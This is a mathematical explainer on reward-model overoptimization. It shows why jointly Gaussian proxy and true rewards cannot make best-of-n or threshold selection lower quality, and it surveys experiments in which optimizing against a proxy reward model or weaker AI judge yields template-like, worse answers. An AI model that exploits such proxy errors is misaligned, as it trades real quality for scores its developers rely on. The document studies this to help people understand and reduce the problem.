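# Why jointly Gaussian proxy and true rewards never produce overoptimization

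## Proxy reward, true reward and the decline that needs explaining

Overoptimization is a fall in the real quality of an AI system's outputs caused by selecting too hard on an imperfect measure of that quality. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest statistical model treats the measure and the real quality as jointly Gaussian, meaning every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. Overoptimization cannot happen in that model, because harder selection always increases quality if the two are positively correlated, however weakly. In experiments on language models, however, quality rises and then falls as selection gets harder.

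The measure usually comes from a reward model. Developers of language models want answers that people would judge helpful or correct, but it is impractical to have people judge every answer. So they collect a limited number of human choices between pairs of answers and train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which the developers use in place of human judgment.

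### Scoring the answers to one prompt

The *true reward*, V, is what the developers want more of. The *proxy reward*, U, is the score they actually select on. The *error*, X = U − V, is the difference between them. (Many papers write "gold reward", "utility" or "goal" for the true reward.)

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a language model repeatedly answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model with 12 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) supplied the proxy reward, and a far larger reward model supplied the true reward. The table below shows the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n answers, for several values of n.

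| n | Winning answer | Proxy reward U | True reward V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| 3 | a pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| 30 | a thing for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.81 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

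(Rounding comes after the subtraction, so a few errors look off by 0.01.)

This procedure, called *best-of-n*, draws n answers, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. At n = 10, the right answer, a sponge, has the highest score. By n = 30, the highest score belongs to an answer that the proxy overrates by 0.81, and by n = 100, to one that the proxy overrates by 1.23.

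The true reward in the table then climbs again, and at n = 30,000 the pothole answer scores higher than the sponge answer. The large reward model's scores also seem to be a poor measure of how good a riddle answer is. This does no harm in this experiment, because Gao and colleagues define the true reward as the large model's output. They also warn that single questions do not follow the clean trend that appears in averages over many questions. Claims about overoptimization are therefore claims about the *expected* true reward, which is the average over many prompts and repeated draws.

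Subtracting V from U makes sense only if the two scores share a scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the unoptimized language model's answers average zero, gave the true reward a variance of one, and rescaled the proxies to match held-out labels. These adjustments don't change which answer best-of-n picks, since it uses only the ranking of the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is then wrong by that constant, but however large it is, best-of-n still picks the best answer and so cannot cause a decline. A decline comes from error that differs between answers, and depends most on how the error is distributed among the highest-scoring answers.

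A second way to select, often easier to handle mathematically, is to fix a threshold c and keep every option whose proxy reward is at least c, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) do in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Raising c, like raising n, pushes selection toward the top of the proxy's ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores, so a reward model could be excellent on 99 answers out of 100 and still choose badly about half of the time.

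### Shortfall and overoptimization

In an invented example, best-of-10 yields answers with an average proxy reward of 1.5 and an average true reward of 0.9, while best-of-100 yields averages of 2.5 and 1.5. The proxy's overestimate of the true reward grows from 0.6 to 1.0. The answers still improve, so the extra ninety draws are worthwhile if sampling takes little compute. This is a *shortfall*, in which the true reward rises by less than the proxy reward does.

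Now suppose best-of-100 gives a proxy reward of 2.5 and a true reward of 0.7. The extra draws made the answers worse. This is *overoptimization*, a fall in expected true reward as selection on the proxy gets stronger.

Shortfall is almost unavoidable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item and so overpays. Similarly, the answer with the highest proxy score tends to be one that the proxy overrates. This does not imply that the answer is worse than the runner-up. The jointly Gaussian model predicts a shortfall whenever the error is independent noise, and it rules out overoptimization whenever the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated.

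When true reward rises but falls short of the forecast, a developer can discount the forecast and keep selecting. Stopping early out of caution would only lower quality. Under overoptimization, true reward eventually declines, so the developer has to stop at the peak or get a better proxy.

The literature does not always distinguish a shortfall of true reward relative to the proxy from a decline in true reward. Gao and colleagues measure overoptimization partly by the gap between proxy and true scores, which can grow while the true reward is still rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, separate the two cases. They call Goodhart's law "benign" when the correlation between proxy and goal, measured only among the selected options, falls to zero while the goal keeps increasing. They show that this happens with a Gaussian goal and a Gaussian error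 if the goal has the larger variance. A falling correlation among the top-scoring answers therefore does not prove that selection has started to lower the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the label "very weak" for the effect of normally distributed error.

Khalaf and colleagues define the decline using a *hacking threshold*, a strength of selection beyond which the true reward drops below its value at the threshold while the proxy reward keeps rising. They also list the four shapes that the curve of true reward can take as selection gets stronger, all of which are possible with an imperfect proxy: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

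### The experiment that measured the decline

People had seen true quality drop under heavy optimization before 2022, but measuring the drop with human judges would have taken an enormous number of labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside 10 percent of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they ran best-of-n with each proxy, and in separate runs trained the language model against the proxy by reinforcement learning, while tracking the 6-billion-parameter model's score.

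To put different amounts of selection on one axis they used the KL divergence: the average, over the outputs that selection yields, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. If a threshold keeps the top hundredth of answers, each kept answer becomes a hundred times likelier, and the KL divergence is log 100, about 4.6. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the quantity as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". For best-of-n the formula is

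KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, which behaves more like a distance. For best-of-n the expected true reward followed the law

R = d(α − βd),

with R = 0 for the unoptimized model, and with α and β fitted separately for each proxy. The αd part is the gain that shows up right away. The βd² part is a loss that is negligible at first and then catches up. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance.

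They chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, so the agreement at large n was a real prediction. However, the larger runs extended the range of d only modestly, because d grows very slowly with n. At n = 1,000 the KL divergence is 5.9 and d is 2.4, while at n = 60,000 the KL divergence is 10 and d is 3.2. For a proxy whose curve peaks at d = 2, the best n is about 150, and by the fitted law, cancelling the whole gain would take about 24 million draws per prompt.

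Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their true reward declined less. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Under reinforcement learning, true reward also rose and then fell, but it followed a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β log d), and the rise and fall took far more KL divergence.

### What the falling curve rules out

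Gao and colleagues then set their curve against the simplest account of an imperfect proxy, in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are Gaussian. In this model the average true reward among answers with a given proxy reward is a straight line, with slope

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the slope is one half, so each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to half a point of expected true reward. More noise makes the slope smaller but never negative, because variances cannot be negative. The expected true reward therefore rises with the proxy reward at every level.

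The measured curve goes down, so the Gaussian model must be wrong about these reward models in some way. Averaging over prompts cannot explain the decline, because if the true reward rises with n on every prompt, the average rises too. So either the noise is not Gaussian, the noise depends on the true reward, the true reward is not Gaussian, or some combination of these holds. Gao and colleagues say more loosely that either the noise breaks the assumptions or some other kind of Goodhart effect is at work.

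At least one of the assumptions looks false in ordinary data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For four prompts, chosen without looking at the rewards, they plotted the true rewards of 8,192 answers each. All four distributions were skewed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The Gaussian model is therefore not literally true, but this doesn't explain the decline. The expected true reward would still rise under many non-Gaussian distributions, and Aouad and colleagues found that a theory built on Gaussian rewards predicted well how the peak true reward grows with the amount of training data.

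Manheim and Garrabrant list four kinds of Goodhart effect. Two require someone to intervene in the system or game the measure, and the other two can arise from selection alone. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is noisy, so selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for a high error, and the true reward is lower than the proxy suggests. In *extremal* Goodhart, the outputs with extreme proxy rewards may differ in kind from the ordinary outputs on which the proxy and the true reward were correlated.

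*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and likens the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The independent-noise model contains only the regressional form. Gao and colleagues suspect that the extremal form causes most of the decline. That explanation depends on how the error behaves far from the reward model's training data.

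### How general the decline is

The same rise and fall has also appeared in newer systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models against a weaker AI judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge also graded the answers every 20 steps. With an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent.

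Yang and colleagues note that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's curve by a constant, so a fixed difference in standards could not explain why the stronger judge's curve bends downward. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes. They also examined the criteria that the weaker judge wrongly passed, and these pointed to template-like answers. Their result is weaker evidence about best-of-n because it concerns training, which can lead a model to give answers it would hardly ever have given before, whereas in best-of-n every candidate comes from the original model.

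Recent results for best-of-n are milder. Gui and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, using public pools of 32 answers per prompt. In six pairings, all on the same set of programming problems, the top eighth of answers by proxy reward were correct less often than the average answer. In one of the six, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Pools of 32 cannot show what happens at n = 1,000, so correctness could still fall in the other 59 pairings under heavier selection. Still, over the range tested, most of these proxies were safe to use and a few were harmful almost at once. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect doesn't tell a developer which kind it is. The developer needs to know whether selecting harder on that particular proxy can lower the true reward.

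## Calculating the gain when both rewards are jointly Gaussian

If the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, whether harder selection can lower the true reward depends on the sign of ρ, the correlation between U and V over the unoptimized model's outputs for one prompt. When ρ is positive, the expected true reward keeps rising as selection gets harder. Its gain is ρ times the gain in proxy reward, with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward. One short argument proves this for best-of-n, thresholds, and a third method that resembles reinforcement learning.

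### Splitting the true reward into two parts

Write μ_U and μ_V for the means of the two rewards, and σ_U and σ_V for their standard deviations. Predict V from U with a straight line, and call whatever the line misses ε:

V = μ_V + ρ(σ_V/σ_U)(U − μ_U) + ε.

V can be written this way for any two rewards, because the equation just defines ε. The slope ρσ_V/σ_U makes ε uncorrelated with U. For most pairs of rewards, ε could still average far below zero among the outputs with the highest proxy reward, as long as its values elsewhere kept the overall correlation at zero. But if two jointly Gaussian variables are uncorrelated, they are also independent. Since ε is a weighted sum of U and V (plus a constant), it is jointly Gaussian with U. The two are therefore independent, so an output's proxy reward gives no information about its ε.

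The conditional mean curve G(s), the average true reward of outputs whose proxy reward equals s, is therefore a straight line:

G(s) = μ_V + ρ(σ_V/σ_U)(s − μ_U).

The variance of true reward around that line is σ_V²(1 − ρ²), and it is the same at every s.

Overoptimization can still occur if each reward is Gaussian on its own but the two are not jointly Gaussian. Let the proxy reward U be a standard normal variable, and let the true reward V equal U when U is between −2 and 2, and −U otherwise. Flipping the sign of both tails leaves a symmetric bell curve unchanged, so V is also standard normal, and its correlation with U is 0.48. But outputs with a proxy reward of 3 have a true reward of −3. As a result, best-of-10 raises the expected true reward by about 0.56, but best-of-100 lowers it by about 2.1. A developer who looks only at a histogram of each reward would miss this problem.

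Now suppose that a selection method looks only at proxy rewards. If U and V are jointly Gaussian, ε is independent of everything the method looks at, so ε still averages zero among the selected outputs. Averaging both sides of the first equation over those outputs gives

(E[V | selected] − μ_V)/σ_V = ρ × (E[U | selected] − μ_U)/σ_U.

If a method raises the average proxy reward by two standard deviations, it raises the average true reward by 2ρ standard deviations. We then only need to calculate how far each method raises the average proxy reward, which involves a single Gaussian.

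### Best-of-n

The winner of best-of-n has a proxy reward that is on average m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. So the expected gain in true reward is

ρσ_V·m_n.

Statisticians have known this formula for decades. They call the V paired with the largest U its *concomitant*. For example, if the third item in a sample has the largest first score, its second score is the concomitant of the maximum (*On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants*, 2023). *The Borel-Cantelli Lemma for Markov Sequences of Events* (2013) traces the concept to papers by David (1973) and Bhattacharya (1974). Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, states the formula for the mean, credits it to David and Galambos, and builds a search algorithm on it. The algorithm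 generates its own Gaussian pairs, so the assumption holds by construction, which is not the case for reward models.

To compute m_n, note that a draw with value x wins if the other n − 1 draws all fall below x, and that any of the n draws could be the winner. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the probability of falling below a given value,

m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, uses a few lines of Python to evaluate twice this integral, which is the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws, 2m_n. For n = 100 he gets 5.015, so m_100 is 2.51. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give an approximation that works on a pocket calculator, m_n ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for n from 2 to 100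 million. For n = 1,000 the result is 3.24.

The table shows the gain in expected true reward, in units of σ_V.

| n | m_n | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 2.92 |

In every column, the gain increases with the number of draws, even for a poor proxy. Improving the proxy can raise the gain as much as taking many more draws. A thousand draws with ρ = 0.3 gain about as much as four draws with ρ = 0.9. The columns are proportional to one another, so going from 10 draws to 100 multiplies the gain by 1.63 whatever the value of ρ, and the gain from a poor proxy levels off no sooner than the gain from a good one.

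The correlation ρ can differ between prompts and may even be negative on some. As long as the rewards are jointly Gaussian on each prompt, the average gain is m_n times the average of ρσ_V over prompts. That average does not depend on n, so the averaged curve also rises throughout, falls throughout, or stays flat if the average is zero.

### Thresholds and reweighting

For selection by a threshold c on the proxy reward, let t be the threshold in standard units, t = (c − μ_U)/σ_U. The average of a standard normal variable above t is

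λ(t) = φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)),

a quantity known as the inverse Mills ratio. The numerator is this simple because the integral of xφ(x) from t upward is exactly φ(t). The gain in expected true reward is ρσ_V·λ(t), and λ(t) always increases with t. Keeping the top 10 percent of outputs gives λ = 1.75, and keeping the top 1 percent gives 2.67. The second figure is a little higher than the 2.51 for best-of-100, because 37 percent of the time a sample of 100 contains nothing from the top 1 percent.

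The third method makes high-scoring outputs more likely without discarding any. It multiplies the probability of each output by exp(U/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This β is a setting of the method and is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' fitted law. A smaller β means stronger selection. Reinforcement learning would ideally reach the same distribution if it maximized the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model.

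Multiplying a bell curve by exp(U/β) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean shifted up by σ_U²/β. In standard units the shift is σ_U/β. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the square of the standardized shift, so the shift equals √(2KL), and the gain in expected true reward is

ρσ_V·√(2KL).

No method can do better than σ_V·√(2KL) with Gaussian true rewards, even if it selects on the true reward itself. Aouad and colleagues prove this in a few lines. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity after selection is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential before selection. Applied to t(V − μ_V), for any positive number t, this gives

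t × gain ≤ KL + t²σ_V²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2KL)/σ_V gives the bound. So reweighting by the proxy achieves exactly a fraction ρ of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence.

Best-of-n is nearly as efficient as reweighting. Best-of-100 raises the proxy reward by 2.51 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 3.62, while reweighting would raise it by 2.69 at the same divergence. The top 1 percent threshold is less efficient. It raises the proxy reward by 2.67 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 4.61, while reweighting would raise it by 3.03.

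Actual reinforcement learning is much further from the ideal. Gao and colleagues point out that training can change a model in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL divergence without increasing reward. For a trained model, a developer should therefore estimate the gain in true reward by multiplying the measured rise in proxy reward by ρ. This estimate is reliable only if training has favored outputs purely for their proxy reward, because the calculation assumes that ε still averages zero.

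### Independent error and the initial slope

When the error is independent Gaussian noise, the covariance of U and V is just Var(V), so the line G(s) has the slope from Gao and colleagues' argument,

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

which is also ρ². This gives the columns of the table a concrete meaning. With ρ = 0.7 the noise has about the same variance as the true reward. With ρ = 0.3 it has about ten times the variance.

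If the true reward V and the error X each have variance one, best-of-100 raises the proxy reward by 3.55 points on average, of which 1.77 is true reward and 1.77 is error. The average gain in true reward is half the gain in proxy reward for every n. The gap between the two gains grows without bound as n increases, but there is no overoptimization because the true reward keeps rising too.

The result can hold approximately even when the error is not Gaussian. Gao and colleagues' proof also covers a Gaussian true reward with an independent error that has any continuous distribution confined to a narrow band. The same straight line then holds up to a correction that becomes negligible, relative to the error's variance, as the band narrows.

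The Gaussian model also helps interpret the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n experiments, R = d(α − βd) with d = √KL. Under reweighting, the Gaussian gain is √2·ρσ_V·d, which is linear in d. Under best-of-n, the gain is nearly linear, since m_n/d rises only from 1.28 at n = 2 to 1.33 at n = 1,000. Fitting the law to jointly Gaussian rewards would therefore give an α of about 1.3ρσ_V and a β of about zero.

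Gao and colleagues interpret α similarly. They use the difference between the proxy reward's slope and α to measure regressional Goodhart, and they attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart.

This reading of α is only approximate, because it requires the proxy reward to rise in proportion to d. In their best-of-n runs, the proxy reward curve bent slightly downward, and a straight line fitted it poorly. If the proxy rewards had been Gaussian, the curve would have bent very slightly upward, so they were probably not quite Gaussian either. However, a bend in the proxy curve does not by itself make the true reward fall.

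### Error that is correlated with the true reward

Independent noise is a strong assumption. A reward model might overrate bad answers and underrate good ones, for example, so that the error tends to be lower when the true reward is higher. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens when V and X are jointly Gaussian and correlated. Let Var(V) = a, Var(X) = b and Cov(V, X) = c. The covariance of U and V is a + c, and the variance of U is a + b + 2c, so the slope of G(s) is

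(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, the slope is 1.25. The error tends to be negative for good answers, so the proxy understates the differences between good and bad ones, and each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to 1.25 points of true reward on average.

The sum a + c can also be negative. The table uses a = 1 and b = 4 and varies c, which must lie between −2 and 2 because a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in absolute value.

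| c | Slope of G(s) | ρ | Gain in V from best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.89 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 1.90 |

At c = −1.5, the error is so large and so negatively correlated with the true reward that a high proxy score usually indicates a bad answer. Best-of-2 already lowers the expected true reward by 0.20, best-of-10 lowers it by 0.54, and drawing more samples lowers it further.

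The true reward never rises first and falls later. Expected true reward is a linear function of proxy reward, so its slope has the same sign at ordinary and extreme proxy rewards. Of the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues list for the true-reward curve, the Gaussian model allows only a steady rise and a steady fall, apart from the flat line at ρ = 0. A developer who trusted the model would need only a small pilot, large enough to tell whether best-of-2 beats a single draw, and could then choose n based on cost alone.

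Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result on the expected true reward for the case a > b, where the true reward has a larger variance than the error. In that case c is always greater than −a, so the true reward always rises. The assumption is stricter than necessary, because their proof in the appendix requires only that |c| < √(ab). Under this weaker condition, the true reward rises whenever a + c is positive.

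They also conclude that negative covariance between error and true reward helps the true reward and positive covariance hurts it. This is correct for a > b and a fixed threshold on the proxy reward, but it usually reverses for best-of-n. With a = 4 and b = 1, raising c from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the slope from 0.88 to 0.75. But it also spreads out the proxy rewards, so the winner of best-of-n has a higher proxy reward, and the gain in true reward rises from 1.75·m_n to 1.84·m_n. The gain from best-of-n depends on ρσ_V, so the slope alone can be misleading.

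### The winner is usually not the best candidate

The average true reward can rise even when many individual choices are bad. Among n candidates, the best has an expected true reward of μ_V + σ_V·m_n, while the one with the highest proxy reward has μ_V + ρσ_V·m_n. The difference, (1 − ρ)σ_V·m_n, grows with n, so the selected output improves on average but falls further behind the best output in the sample. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) measures loss against the same benchmark in a different setting, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In the limit, each option's score and true reward are jointly Gaussian there too.

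David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, studied how an item selected by one score ranks on a second. With ρ = 0.7 and n = 100, the item with the highest proxy reward ranks about ninth in true reward on average.

More draws can also make the answer to a particular prompt worse. Pham gives the variance of the winner's true reward, which is

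σ_V²(1 − ρ²) + ρ²σ_V²·Var(max),

where Var(max) is the variance of the largest of n standard normal draws. The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first is there at every n. Suppose a developer with a ρ = 0.7 proxy draws ten answers to a prompt, picks the winner, then draws ninety more and picks again. On roughly one prompt in five, the second winner has a lower true reward than the first. The riddle from Gao and colleagues' experiment, where a sponge won at n = 10 and a tornado at n = 100, could therefore have come from a perfectly Gaussian pair of rewards. Only the fall in the average over many prompts could not.

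A developer who can get a small number of better judgments can recover much of the loss by keeping the k answers with the highest proxy rewards, having people judge those, and taking the best. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* describes the distance between the best of such a shortlist and the best of the whole sample as a fundamental problem in applications. In the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.7 and n = 1,000, the answer with the highest proxy reward gains 2.27 standard deviations, the best of the top ten gains about 3.0, and the best of all thousand gains 3.24. The shortlist helps because ε varies as much among the top ten as among any other ten answers, so the judges can still find one with a high ε.

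### Returns diminish quickly

For large n, m_n grows very slowly, like √(2 ln n). Pham notes that this approximation converges slowly and is too high at practical sizes, giving 3.03 for n = 100 when the true value is 2.51. Each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before. Going from 1 draw to 10 adds 1.54ρσ_V, from 10 to 100 adds 0.97ρσ_V, and from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73ρσ_V. Doubling the gain of best-of-10 takes nearly 600 draws.

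At n = 100, one more draw adds about 0.004ρσ_V. A developer may well decide that this is not worth the compute.

### Correlation fades among the selected outputs

A proxy looks much worse when checked only on its top-scoring outputs. The table shows this for ρ = 0.7 and several thresholds. The correlation is between U and V among the kept outputs only, and the gain is in units of σ_V.

| Outputs kept | Gain in expected true reward | Correlation among kept outputs |
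|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0.70 |
| top 50 percent | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| top 10 percent | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| top 1 percent | 1.87 | 0.29 |
| top 0.1 percent | 2.36 | 0.25 |

The kept outputs have similar proxy rewards, and the higher the threshold, the more similar they are. The spread of ε doesn't shrink. So a growing share of the differences in true reward among the kept outputs comes from ε, and the proxy accounts for less and less. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this fading correlation "benign", because the true reward keeps rising. In standardized form, their formula for the correlation at high thresholds is

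ρ / (t√(1 − ρ²)),

with t the threshold in standard deviations above the mean. The decline is slow, and slower still for a very good proxy, since the formula blows up as ρ approaches one.

The slope of the line is the same among the kept outputs as in the whole population, because selecting on U does not change the average true reward at a given U. The correlation does change, so the slope is the better quantity to measure among outputs with high proxy rewards. But among the top 1 percent of outputs, the proxy rewards have only about a tenth of their original variance, and estimating the slope to a given precision therefore takes roughly ten times as many labeled outputs as it does over the whole population.

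## Finding the condition that prevents a decline

The Gaussian argument used the fact that ε, the part of the true reward that the straight-line prediction misses, is independent of the proxy reward, but a much weaker condition is enough. If the conditional mean curve G(s) never falls, selecting harder on the proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The curve can bend or flatten, and the true rewards can scatter around it more at some scores than at others. Many pairs of rewards that are far from Gaussian meet this condition, but a high correlation does not guarantee it.

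### Best-of-n and the proxy's ranking

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy rewards, so it selects the same output if we replace each reward with its quantile u, the fraction of the model's outputs for that prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at quantile u. Q is the curve G with its horizontal axis relabeled, so the two rise and fall together.

By the argument that gave the integral for m_n, the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). The expected true reward of best-of-n, written B(n), is therefore

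B(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this identity. They credit the set-up to Khalaf and colleagues, who put the proxy rewards on a uniform scale and worked out where on that scale the winner falls. For jointly Gaussian rewards, Q(u) is μ_V plus ρσ_V times the standard normal quantile at u, and the integral gives the familiar gain of ρσ_V·m_n. The identity also holds for any joint distribution with continuous proxy scores and a bounded Q. Two proxies with very different histograms give the same B(n) at every n if they share Q.

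The effect of one more draw follows from the same reasoning. A new draw matters only if it beats the current best, and the expected true reward then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The winner jumps over a given level u if all n earlier draws fell below u and the new one lands above it, which has probability u^n(1 − u). So

B(n+1) − B(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n(1 − u) dQ(u).

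The integral adds up all the rises and falls of Q, weighting each by the chance that an extra draw moves the winner from below that point to above it. These weights are never negative, so if Q never falls, an extra draw cannot lower the expected true reward.

The other selection methods need the same condition. If G never falls, raising a threshold doesn't lower the average true reward, because the lowest-scoring outputs it discards also have the lowest true reward on average. Reweighting by exp(U/β) with a smaller β doesn't lower it either, because this moves probability from lower scores to higher ones.

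### Counting the turns

The weight u^n(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the 101st draw depends mostly on Q near the 99th percentile. A fall in Q that affects only the top few percent of outputs can therefore have little effect at small n but dominate at large n.

Suppose, for example, that Q(u) = u − u^100. The average true reward rises with the proxy's ranking over the bottom 95 percent of outputs, then falls to zero at the top. A single draw has an expected true reward of 0.49. Best-of-10 raises it to 0.82, best-of-100 brings it back to 0.49, and best-of-1,000 lowers it to 0.09.

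Here Q has one peak, and so does B(n). Gui and colleagues prove that B(n) never has more turns than Q. When Q has a single peak at u*, an extra draw gains from the part of Q below u* and loses from the part above it. As n grows, the weights on both parts shrink, but those above u* shrink more slowly. The losses therefore eventually outweigh the gains, and once an extra draw lowers the expected true reward, every later draw lowers it too. When Q has more than one turn, Gui and colleagues adapt the proof of Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of positive roots of a polynomial by the number of sign changes in its coefficients.

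B(n) can also increase at every step even if Q falls over part of its range. Suppose the bottom 40 percent of outputs have an average true reward of 1, the next 20 percent have 0, and the top 40 percent have 2. Q falls and then rises, yet B(n) increases from 1.20 to 1.44 to 1.63 and on toward 2. A rising Q is therefore sufficient to prevent a decline in B(n), but not necessary. For large n, however, B(n) depends mostly on the top of the ranking, so if Q is falling in its last stretch, B(n) eventually falls.

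Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that B(n) has at most one turn whenever the true reward is bounded and non-negative. This is true if Q itself has at most one turn, but not in general. Take a proxy that ranks the outputs in four groups:

| Group, from lowest proxy reward to highest | Share of outputs | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| bottom | 45 percent | 0 |
| second | 45 percent | 1 |
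| third | 5 percent | 0 |
| top | 5 percent | 1 |

B(n) rises from 0.50 to 0.80 at n = 4, falls to 0.74 at n = 13, and then rises again, reaching 0.93 at n = 50. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later increase.

Averaging over prompts preserves the identity, with Q replaced by its average. If Q rises on every prompt, the average rises too. But if each prompt's curve has a single peak and the peaks lie at different quantiles, the average can change direction several times. Gui and colleagues give the example of easy prompts whose curves peak early and hard prompts whose curves peak late.

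### Independent error with a log-concave density

G never falls, whatever the distribution of the true reward, if the error is independent of the true reward and has a *log-concave* density. A density is log-concave if its logarithm curves downward or is straight everywhere. The Gaussian, uniform and logistic densities are log-concave, as is the Laplace, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails.

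An example shows why. An answer with a proxy reward of 3 could have a true reward of 1 and a proxy error of 2, or a true reward of 0 and a proxy error of 3. If the proxy reward rises to 4, the errors for the same two true rewards become 3 and 4. The table shows how many times more likely the smaller error is than the larger one.

| Error distribution (scale 1) | Proxy reward 3 | Proxy reward 4 |
|---|---|---|
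| Gaussian | 12.2 | 33.1 |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.9 | 2.5 |

With Gaussian error, the higher score makes the better answer a more likely explanation. With Laplace error, it doesn't change the relative likelihood of the explanations. The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than the Gaussian, and its density is not log-concave. With Student-t error, the higher score makes the better answer a less likely explanation.

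Log-concavity is exactly the condition under which this ratio never falls, for any two errors and any increase in score. A higher proxy reward then shifts probability toward higher true rewards. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) gives a short proof that every quantile of the true reward, as well as its mean, is at least as high at a higher score. The conclusion therefore holds under any change of scale for the true reward. For example, neither the average number of points nor the share of answers above a pass mark falls as the score rises.

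Efron proved a related theorem in 1965 about sums of independent log-concave variables, which the review *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) presents. Applied to U = V + X, the theorem implies that if both densities are log-concave, the average true reward and the average error never fall as the proxy reward increases. High proxy rewards then come partly from higher true reward and partly from larger error, as in the Gaussian model.

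With Gaussian error, the slope of the curve has a simple form:

G′(s) = Var(V | U = s) / Var(X).

The curve is steep where outputs with the same proxy reward differ a lot in true reward, and flat where they barely differ. If V is also Gaussian, the variance in the numerator is constant and the curve is a straight line, as in the Gaussian model.

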